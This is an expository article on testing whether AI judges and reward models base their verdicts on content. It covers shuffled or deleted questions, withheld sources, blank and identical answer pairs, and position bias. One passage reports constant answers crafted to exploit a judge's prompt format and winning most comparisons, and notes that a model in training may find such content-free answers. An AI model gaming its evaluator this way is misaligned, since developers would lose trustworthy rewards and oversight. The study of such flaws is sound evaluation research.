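# Detecting when a model's evaluation ignores the content it evaluates

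## AI judges, and what it means for a verdict to depend on content

An AI judge is a language model used to evaluate text, usually text that another language model wrote. Researchers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, companies use them to monitor their products, and AI developers use their verdicts to train new models. The main attraction is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

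An AI judge produces a verdict, and often a fluent justification, whether or not the verdict depends much on the content being judged. A verdict can match what people would have said while depending on little more than the length of the answer. Researchers can test for this, but they first have to define what it means for a verdict to depend on content.

### What judges produce

Judges have three common outputs: a score for one text, say from 1 to 10; a choice of the better of two answers to the same question; and a written critique that points out faults. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the one-text format pointwise and the two-text format pairwise. The two formats can give conflicting results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, describes how a judge can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then fail to prefer A when it sees them together.

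Many judge prompts ask for more than one output. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes a prompt with the full constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, followed by a question and several candidate answers. The judge must explain in two or three sentences which answer is best under the constitution, then give that answer's number on a final line.

A reward model is a narrower tool than an AI judge, trained to output a single number for a text. Developers use that number to train another model or to pick among its outputs. The reward model's standards are fixed when its training ends, whereas anyone can change a judge's standards by rewriting a sentence in its prompt.

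### How a verdict becomes a reward

The best-known use of AI verdicts in training is constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted a harmless assistant without collecting human labels of harm, so they wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them.

In the first phase, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The model then criticises its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and uses the critique to rewrite it. Bai and colleagues repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

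In the second phase, the newly trained model writes two answers to a prompt, and a judge compares them. The judge reads the conversation, one principle and both answers, labeled (A) and (B). One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Bai and colleagues read the judge's verdict from the probabilities it assigned to (A) and (B), without needing it to write anything. They scaled the two probabilities to add up to one, so a label might be 0.6 to 0.4. They combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a reward model on the mixture. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the answering model so that its outputs earned higher rewards.

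This second phase is an instance of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change from the older human-feedback method as one substitution: the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 gives way to the probability that a model does. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, its implied probability of preferring y₁ is

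P(y₁ preferred) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)),

and training pushes this towards the judge's label. For a label of 0.6 to 0.4, the two scores should end up about 0.41 apart. The principle doesn't appear in r. Any influence it has on the final model must come through the labels, so if the judge paid no attention to the principle, nothing later in the process puts it back.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no reward model, in which the reward comes directly from the judge. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

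RLAIF worked by the standards of the time. Using Google's PaLM 2 models, Lee and colleagues found that human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. These results don't show what the AI judge's labels depended on, because they measure only the finished model's summaries.

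### Three inputs, and three ways to ignore one

A verdict can be written as J(x, y, c), where x is the question or source material, y is the text being judged (or the pair of texts, when the judge has to choose), and c is the rule (principle) or list of criteria (rubric) that the judge is told to apply.

A judge can ignore any of the three. If it ignores x, a polished summary of the wrong article gets full marks. If it ignores y, every answer gets the same verdict. If it ignores c, it picks the same answer whether it is told to choose the less harmful one or the more concise one, presumably because it applies the same general standard of a good answer in both cases. This last failure is easy to miss because the verdicts may be reasonable even though they don't depend on the principle.

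Content dependence puts a number on this. It is the expected change in J when one input is replaced and the other two stay fixed. For the judged text,

D_y = E[ |J(x, y, c) − J(x, y′, c)| ],

where y′ is the replacement text and E is the average over many examples. When the verdicts are categories and not numbers, a changed verdict counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. D_x and D_c work the same way for the question and the rubric. The value depends heavily on how one picks the replacement, and a careless choice can make a bad judge look attentive.

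Content dependence is different from accuracy. A judge that misread its instructions and reversed every correct verdict would depend on content completely and be wrong every time. Content dependence is also different from repeatability, since a judge that gives every answer the same verdict is perfectly repeatable but ignores content. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a case close to this, from tests of 21 judges in March and April 2026. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability of the judges that were re-run, at 0.992 out of 1. But it favoured answers in one position in the prompt, and its chance-corrected score on a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers was the third lowest of the 21.

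### Agreement with people can be empty

People most often quote a judge's agreement with human verdicts. Suppose human reviewers read 100 answers and find 80 of them acceptable. A judge that says "acceptable" every time, without reading anything, agrees with the reviewers 80% of the time, which looks respectable in a results table.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that would arise by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict:

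κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The judge gives the verdict "acceptable" 100% of the time and the reviewers give it 80% of the time, so chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0 / 0.2 = 0.

Shuffling the answers gives the same diagnosis without human labels. Each question gets an answer written for a different question, and the judge runs again. Nearly all the answers are now useless, but all 100 verdicts stay the same, so D_y is zero.

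A judge that accepts all 80 good answers and catches 10 of the 20 bad ones has 90% agreement and a kappa of about 0.62. A judge that accepts every answer has only ten points less agreement, but its kappa is 0.

Some AI judges have come close to accepting everything they are shown. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models released between 2023 and 2025 check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. High overall accuracy hid this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that mix, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but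 accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the same arithmetic it would be right about 82% of the time, so ranking by raw agreement would put it below a judge that accepted everything without reading it.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that kappa can also mislead, because it can fall towards zero when one verdict is rare, even if the judge handles the rare cases well. It therefore makes sense to report the two rates separately, as Jain and colleagues did. Newer judges do much better on some tasks. On JudgeBench, the benchmark of objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

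### A judge that only measures length

A positive kappa doesn't show that a judge's verdicts depend on content either. Suppose that, of the same 100 answers, 70 of the 80 acceptable ones run past 150 words and 15 of the 20 unacceptable ones don't. A judge that accepts anything over 150 words agrees with the reviewers on 85 answers and has a kappa of 0.57, even if it can't understand the language the answers are written in.

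Shuffling the answers among the questions doesn't clearly expose a judge that goes by length, because each answer keeps its length and about 38 of the 100 verdicts change. Someone who checked only whether verdicts changed would conclude that the judge was reading the answers. But the judge still accepts 75 answers, even though all of them are now paired with the wrong questions. A cleaner test is to replace each answer with a wrong one of the same length, which changes none of this judge's verdicts.

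A judge can beat chance on public benchmarks without using the content of the answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that uses only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human votes between pairs of answers, it matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, was designed so that the correct answer would not simply be the longer one, but the correction went too far, and picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs.

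These benchmark results show that agreement with such labels can't rule out that a judge decides by length, but they don't show that current judges do so. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they used a single prompt and warn against generalising from it.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Checking that an AI judge's verdict depends on content takes two kinds of edit. The first changes something that matters under the rubric, and the verdict should change with it, which shows sensitivity. The second changes something that doesn't matter under the rubric, and the verdict should stay the same, which shows invariance. A judge that goes only by length fails both tests, because its verdict stays the same when a wrong date replaces a correct one but flips when filler is added to a short answer.

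Chen and colleagues measure whether a verdict depends on content with two rates: the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that always says "acceptable" scores (1, 0), and one that changes its verdict after every edit scores (0, 1). Both judges are worthless, though each gets a perfect score on one rate. Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both rates because an average would give each judge 0.5.

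Which edits count as harmless depends on the rubric, c. Making a sentence more formal shouldn't affect a verdict on accuracy, but it should affect one on tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it is harmless, since changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false while a full paraphrase leaves it true. Harmless edits are also hard to make. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler, it added phrases like "as is well known", which human readers took as new claims. They eventually dropped their length edits because the readers couldn't agree on whether the meaning had changed.

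Seven judges were then tested on the remaining edits and asked whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Human annotators had decided which edits made a claim overreach. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the meaningful edits, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. All seven are small or inexpensive models, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026. If the study had tested only invariance, though, these judges would have scored very well. Some testing tools now include both kinds of edit. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates edits that should change a verdict, as well as paraphrases and layout changes that shouldn't.

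### Looking inside the judge

All of these tests examine only the judge's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also investigate how it reaches a verdict. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word. Researchers can study these activations in two basic ways.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the answer being judged contains an error. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) draws this distinction. A judge's activations could indicate that an answer contains an error even if the error has no effect on the judge's score.

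Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as saving activations from one run of a model and writing them over the corresponding activations in a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activations at one layer and one word with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", those activations carried information that determines the answer. To test a judge, the researcher could use two prompts that contain the same answer with and without a planted error, and measure how patching changes the score.

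A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The information may be elsewhere, or several components may have to act together to change the output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much the usual method of patching one place at a time can miss. In an idealised case where the output is a cubic function of two linearly connected components, this method cannot detect 30% of the function's degrees of freedom. With five components, it cannot detect 71.4%.

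## Removing the question or the source material

The simplest way to find out whether a judge uses an input is to remove it and see whether the verdicts change. Researchers developed this method, and learned some of its pitfalls, on an older task called natural language inference. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

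### Classifiers that saw half of each item

Natural language inference labels describe how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so nobody should be able to predict them from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that never saw the premise. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI dataset correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for guessing.

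The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers had to invent one hypothesis of each kind for a given premise, and they seem to have used shortcuts. They often contradicted a premise by adding "no" or "nobody", or by writing that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote true hypotheses by making the premise vaguer, for example by changing a dog to an animal. Neutral hypotheses often included an invented purpose, which made them longer.

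Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test items by whether this classifier had labeled them correctly. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, so its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability to do inference.

A classifier like this is called a partial-input baseline. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) built them for ten inference datasets and argued that every new dataset should come with one. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that this baseline beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on sentences written by three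 language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models leave similar clues.

When a partial-input baseline does well, a high score on the dataset is weak evidence that a model used the full input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can be flawed even when the baseline fails. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F and neutral if it contained D. Since A appeared equally often with all three labels, neither code word alone revealed the label, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding any English.

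Something similar happens in real data. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With that word, it solved 15% of the items it had previously failed. For example, it correctly called the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it had the word "camera". The most similar training examples paired premises about children smiling at a camera with hypotheses about crying.

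### Whether a judge uses the clue

A partial-input baseline shows that the data contains a clue, but not whether a model given the whole input relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger raised this question in 2022. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), they proposed answering it with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input.

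Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, did this for AI judges that look for mistakes in the logs of AI agents. One set had 311 logs, each with 30 steps and a single error injected by the benchmark's creators. The judge had to name the faulty step, which properly requires comparing steps. In one log, for example, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step notes that the book wasn't there. But a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the error in all 311 logs. An even cruder method, picking the last step with any written reasoning, was right 99.7% of the time because the agent's reasoning almost always stopped right after the injected error.

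Off-the-shelf judges made little use of this clue. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, so that the clue pointed to the wrong step, the two judges' scores fell by only 4.2 and 9.0 points. Xu and Gao also trained two small open models on the benchmark's own labels. These scored at least 99.7%, but the same edit lowered their scores by between 31 and 99 points. The judges that came to depend on the clue were the ones trained on the labels. Reward models also learn from labels, so they are obvious candidates for this failure.

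### Deleting the question from a reward model's input

The best-known test of this kind on reward models is *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce. They tested four open reward models that score solutions to math problems. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the four were process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and for these they used the score of the last step. The other was an outcome reward model, which gives a single score. The problems came from five datasets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH500, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math to competition problems (OlympiadBench).

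Xu and colleagues changed the reward model's input in several ways:

- They deleted the question and kept the solution.
- They shuffled the questions, so that each solution came with the wrong one.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.
- They cut the first half of the solution, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

Xu and colleagues first measured how far each change moved the score, in either direction, using 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question moved the score least, shuffling moved it moderately, and changing the numbers moved it the most of the three, especially on GSM8K. Removing all the working also moved scores a lot. They concluded that reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is coherent and depend little on whether it solves the problem.

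They also tested whether the changes affected which solution was chosen. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. With the 1.5B reward model, average accuracy for N of 4, 8 and 16 was 66.2%, 66.2% and 66.5% when the reward model's input included the question, and 65.3%, 66.0% and 66.1% when it didn't.

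These numbers aren't strong evidence that the reward model hardly needs the question. The model writing the solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 64.4% without the reward model, which added only about two points, so there was little gain to lose by deleting the question. The differences are also noisy. On MATH500, accuracy was slightly higher without the question at all three values of N.

The two Llama reward models give a better test because they selected among solutions from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model, which left more room for improvement. The table shows average accuracy (%) for N = 8 on four of the datasets.

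| Reward model | No selection | With question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the Llama outcome model, selection added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so deleting the question removed more than a quarter of the benefit. Cutting the first half of the solution instead lowered accuracy to the same level, 32.2%. By this measure the question mattered as much as half the solution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it matters little.

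The last column shows even more clearly that the Llama reward models used the question when they had one. If they had ignored it, they would still have scored about 35% and 33% when given the wrong question. Instead, they did no better than picking a solution at random.

The large score change when the problem's numbers are altered supports the same conclusion. A good reward model should behave roughly this way, since a correct solution to the original problem is usually wrong for the altered one. However, Xu and colleagues measured only the size of the score change for this edit and didn't run best-of-N selection with it, so their results don't show whether the edit changed which solution ranked first.

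A change in scores need not change any choice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, set out the reason. Suppose a reward model's score changes from r(x, y) to

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the question. Every answer to that question moves up or down by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If an altered question lowers the scores of all 32 solutions by 0.4, the average score change is large and the selected solution is the same as before. The reverse can happen too. If two solutions are nearly tied, a tiny change in score can swap them.

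### A missing question, a wrong question and a contradictory question

A reward model might do fairly well without the question because the solution often contains it. Take the problem "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs. How many eggs does she have?" and the solution "4 boxes with 6 eggs each make 4 × 6 = 24 eggs." Deleting the problem removes almost no information, because anyone can reconstruct it from the solution. A careful human marker could still grade this solution, and that wouldn't show that the marker ignores the question when it is provided.

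Deletion tests whether the answer alone contains enough information for the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may be ignoring the question or inferring it from the answer, and deletion can't distinguish between the two.

Shuffling the questions among the answers tests whether the judge detects that an answer belongs to a different question. If a solution about eggs appears under a question about train speeds, a judge could detect the mismatch by comparing topics, without checking any arithmetic. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of careful reading, but a judge that fails it gives strong evidence that it ignores the question.

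A contradictory question tests whether a judge checks details. If the question is changed so that Mia buys 5 boxes, the topic and wording still match, and only a judge that compares the numbers will detect the contradiction. A judge that only matched topics would react to shuffled questions but miss the changed number. The reward models that Xu and colleagues tested reacted more to changed numbers than to shuffled questions, so topic matching can't fully explain their scores.

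The effect of removing a question depends on how much of it the answer repeats. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers to everyday requests after replacing every request with the same instruction, such as "Please respond." They tested a wide range of open reward models and two recent judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Scores still clustered by the original request because answers to the same request have a lot in common. For the two Claude judges, the share of score variation that lay between requests changed by less than 0.06.

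But the clusters no longer matched human opinion. The correlation between a request's average model score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real requests, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction. The models had relied on the requests to identify which ones had received helpful answers. Part of the drop may also be because a detailed answer to "Please respond." is an odd input that may never have appeared in a reward model's training data.

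### Splitting a reward into two parts

Instead of asking whether a reward model uses the question at all, one can ask how much of its preference comes from the answers alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

The prompt-free part, r₂, depends only on the answer. The prompt-related part, r₁, needs both the answer and the question.

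Many pairs of functions add up to the same r, so Mao and colleagues need a rule for choosing one. They work with the gap between two answers, Δr(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), because the gap determines which answer the model prefers. The prompt-free gap Δr₂ is the number that satisfies

E[ σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂) ] = 1/2, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The average E runs over the questions that might have produced these two answers, weighted by how likely each is. Since σ turns a gap into a probability of preferring y₁, the equation means that subtracting the prompt-free gap leaves the model with no preference, on average, until it is given the question. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so repeatedly halving an interval can find the solution.

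With two equally likely questions, the prompt-free gap Δr₂ is the average of the gaps under each question. If the gap is 3 under one question and 1 under the other, Δr₂ is 2 and the question contributes +1 or −1. If the gap is 2 under both, the whole preference is prompt-free. If it is 2 under one and −2 under the other, Δr₂ is zero and the preference depends entirely on the question.

Mao and colleagues found a large prompt-free part in the rewards given by QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model. They took pairs of answers from two of its training datasets and recomputed the reward gap between the answers in each pair, using questions drawn at random from the same data. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the question had little effect. Standard training allows this because its objective is only to widen the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected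 one, and most pairs of answers appear in the data with a single question. The model can therefore learn that one answer is better without learning how that depends on the question.

By contrast, the mathematics reward models made much worse selections when they received the wrong question. The models and tasks differ in too many ways to say why, but the contrast means that neither result describes reward models in general.

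A reward model can reasonably prefer one response to another without seeing the prompt, since gibberish is a bad answer to any question. The preference is a fault when it reflects something like a bias toward long answers. Mao and colleagues trained reward models first on pairs of responses whose scores differed little without the prompt, and these models did better than their baselines on standard tests.

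The formula also has the same weakness as deletion. If an answer restates its question so fully that only one question could have produced it, the average has a single term and the equation gives Δr₂ = Δr. The whole preference then counts as prompt-free, even if the reward model compared the answer closely with the question.

### Withholding the source

When evaluating summaries and answers based on documents, the judge needs the source more than the question. *Does Context Matter?*, by Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), introduced a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of such answers. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 20 models tested, was consistently right on only about 55% of the pairs. But the benchmark always supplies the source, so a low score could mean that a judge ignored the source or misunderstood it.

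In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran a comparison on seven public datasets, changing only what the judge was shown. All three work for the company Hosho, and they share their prompts and logs only on request, but they did report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set beforehand.

One of their examples shows why a judge may need more than the answer. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the retrieved passages didn't give a cost. Given only this reply, a judge found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

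Kumar and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 claims from a fact-checking benchmark. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge catches and the share of good claims it accepts. A score of 0.5 is chance. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but its extra capability did almost nothing to make up for a missing document.

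These judges clearly used the source on some tasks, but not on all of them. On long-document summaries, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Someone who saw only the prompt would have no reason to suspect that the source made so little difference.

Giving the judge the wrong source had a different effect from giving it none. On questions answered from retrieved passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 61% of the marked errors without the passages, 76% with passages from an unrelated question and 92% with the right ones. But over three pooled runs, it also made about 21 unfounded complaints per error-free answer with the wrong passages, compared with about 12 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. With the wrong passages, it complained more about everything, and some of the extra complaints happened to identify real errors. Another language model matched the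 complaints to the errors, so the exact percentages are less certain than those from the fact-checking benchmark.

Removing most of a source can also have little effect even when the judge uses the source. When the judge received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. Someone who tested the judge by deleting the other 89% would wrongly conclude that it hadn't been using the source.

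In one case, removing the question improved the verdicts. On short factual questions, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw both the question and the answer, but 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own, often mistaken, idea of the right answer. They couldn't confirm this because the two prompts also differed in wording.

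### Revising on the advice of a judge without the source

Kumar and colleagues also measured what happens when a model acts on such a judge's complaints. They used 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and the program checked the revision.

The original responses met 84% of the requirements. They met 70% after the models revised them using feedback from a judge that had seen only the response, and 87% after the models were told to revise without any feedback. Revisions based on the judge's feedback met 90 requirements that the originals had missed but missed 331 that the originals had met, compared with 98 and 56 for revisions without feedback. In a longer run on 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one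 round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, since a judge of instruction-following would normally be given the instructions. The judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements, as might happen if a company kept those in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. On factual questions, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% when the model revised using feedback from a judge that had the question but not the source. It also fell to 74% when the model revised without feedback, so most of the drop may have come from revising itself. On arithmetic problems, feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the problem lowered accuracy from 88% to 85%, which could be chance, while revising without feedback lowered it to 69%.

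With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, feedback written without the relevant material again lowered scores on all three tasks, by 9.2 points on instructions, 7.3 on factual questions and 3.7 on arithmetic. When Haiku had the material, its feedback raised the scores by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. Gemini's feedback was less useful even with the material. Arithmetic scores ended 2 points below the start, a difference within the range of chance, because most of Gemini's complaints about the solutions were wrong.

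## Giving the judge identical, blank or constant answers

Most checks on a judge require someone to know which answer is better, and people often disagree about that. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the judge answers whose correct verdict is obvious. Two identical answers should tie, and an answer unrelated to the question should fail. If the judge gets either case wrong, a difference of taste can't explain the error.

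These controls can reveal behavior that may not show up in ordinary test data. For example, a judge that always picks a winner will pick one even between two copies of the same text.

### Answers unrelated to the question

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answers in view. They then replaced the real answers with four sets of dummy answers. The first set was "Yes" to every question, the second was "Sure" to every question, and the third repeated each question. All three should score zero. The fourth set copied a reference answer word for word, so it should get full marks.

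Some judges marked many of the irrelevant answers correct, most notably Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model that agreed fairly well with people on real answers. Answering "Yes" or "Sure" fooled judges more than repeating the question did. Some judges also rejected answers copied from the reference list.

Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge given an irrelevant answer may grade one of the reference answers in its prompt instead, but they didn't test this. Their estimates of leniency suggest that a judge may also mark answers correct by default. They modelled each judge as giving the right verdict some of the time and a default verdict otherwise. By this estimate, Llama 2 70B gave the right verdict 66% of the time and marked the answer correct in 99% of the remaining cases. Such a judge would accept about a third of all wrong answers, whatever their content.

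*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that plain constant answers won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while one constant answer built to exploit the prompt's format won 76.9%. A judge that rejects ordinary dummy answers may therefore still accept a content-free answer that a model finds during training.

Unrelated answers can also be sensible answers to other questions. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) took 545 student answers to questions about handling difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project, and shuffled them among the questions. Their scoring system used OpenAI's GPT-5-series models to identify features of each answer and a statistical formula to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

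The average score fell sharply, from 3.11 to 1.69, when an answer appeared under a question about a different skill. Answers with about half their characters scrambled averaged nearly the same, at 1.70. But only 35% of the misplaced answers got the minimum score. When the new question tested the same skill as the original, the average was 2.38 and only 13% got the minimum.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the scoring system ignored the question. The system had to reward collaboration, and an answer about settling one quarrel can show a talent for collaboration even if the question was about a different quarrel. An unrelated answer has an obvious correct score only if the rubric gives no marks to irrelevant answers.

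### Identical and blank answers

When the two answers are identical, the correct verdict is a tie under any rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used such pairs as a quick check, and the judges always called a tie.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, turned this check into a measurement. A light sensor produces a small current even in total darkness, which engineers call its dark current. The equivalent for a judge is a preference between two answers that don't differ at all:

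DC = P(the judge picks a winner | A = B, and A is not blank).

Restricting the test to answers that aren't blank made a large difference. Usami and colleagues gave three small open judges 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs containing only spaces or similar characters. Llama 3.1 8B tied on all 40 ordinary pairs but chose a winner in all 80 blank ones. An earlier version of the paper pooled these results and reported a false-preference rate of 67% (80 out of 120). Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the judge usually picks a winner between identical answers, though it never did so with ordinary text.

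The 80 out of 80 result on blank answers is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test covers only two prompts, each repeated 40 times with the randomness in the judge's output set to zero. Whether the fault matters depends on the system around the judge. If two models crash and return nothing, this judge would award one of them a win, but many systems would reject empty answers before the judge received them.

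Passing the duplicate test on ordinary text is fairly weak evidence of careful judging, because the judge only has to notice that the two texts match. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also tested similar but not identical answers, which they got by asking GPT-3.5 the same question twice. When the two answers swapped places, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of these pairs, and Anthropic's Claude v1 on 24%.

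### Three kinds of false preference

When a judge picks a winner between two different but equally good answers, it may be responding to the wording or to the order. Swapping the answers helps to tell these apart. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs in which both answers met the same items on a checklist in different words, and ran each pair in both orders. Besides two ties, there are three possible outcomes:

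- The judge picks the same answer both times, which is a stable content choice.
- The judge picks the same position both times, so a different answer wins each time.
- The judge picks a winner in one order and ties in the other, which is a one-sided commitment.

If S, P and O are the shares of pairs with these outcomes, the false-preference rate over all verdicts is

F = S + P + O/2.

The last term is halved because the judge names a winner in only one of the pair's two verdicts. The counts for the three judges were as follows.

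| Judge | Same answer twice | Same position twice | One winner, one tie | Two ties | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 0.26 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B have almost the same false-preference rate for different reasons. Llama chose by position on nearly every pair, while Qwen2.5 14B chose the same answer in both orders on almost half of them. Consistently choosing one answer is a false preference only if the checklist covers everything that matters. Nobody had confirmed that the two answers were equally good in other respects, so there may have been a good reason to prefer one. But when a judge picks the same position after the answers are swapped, its two verdicts contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

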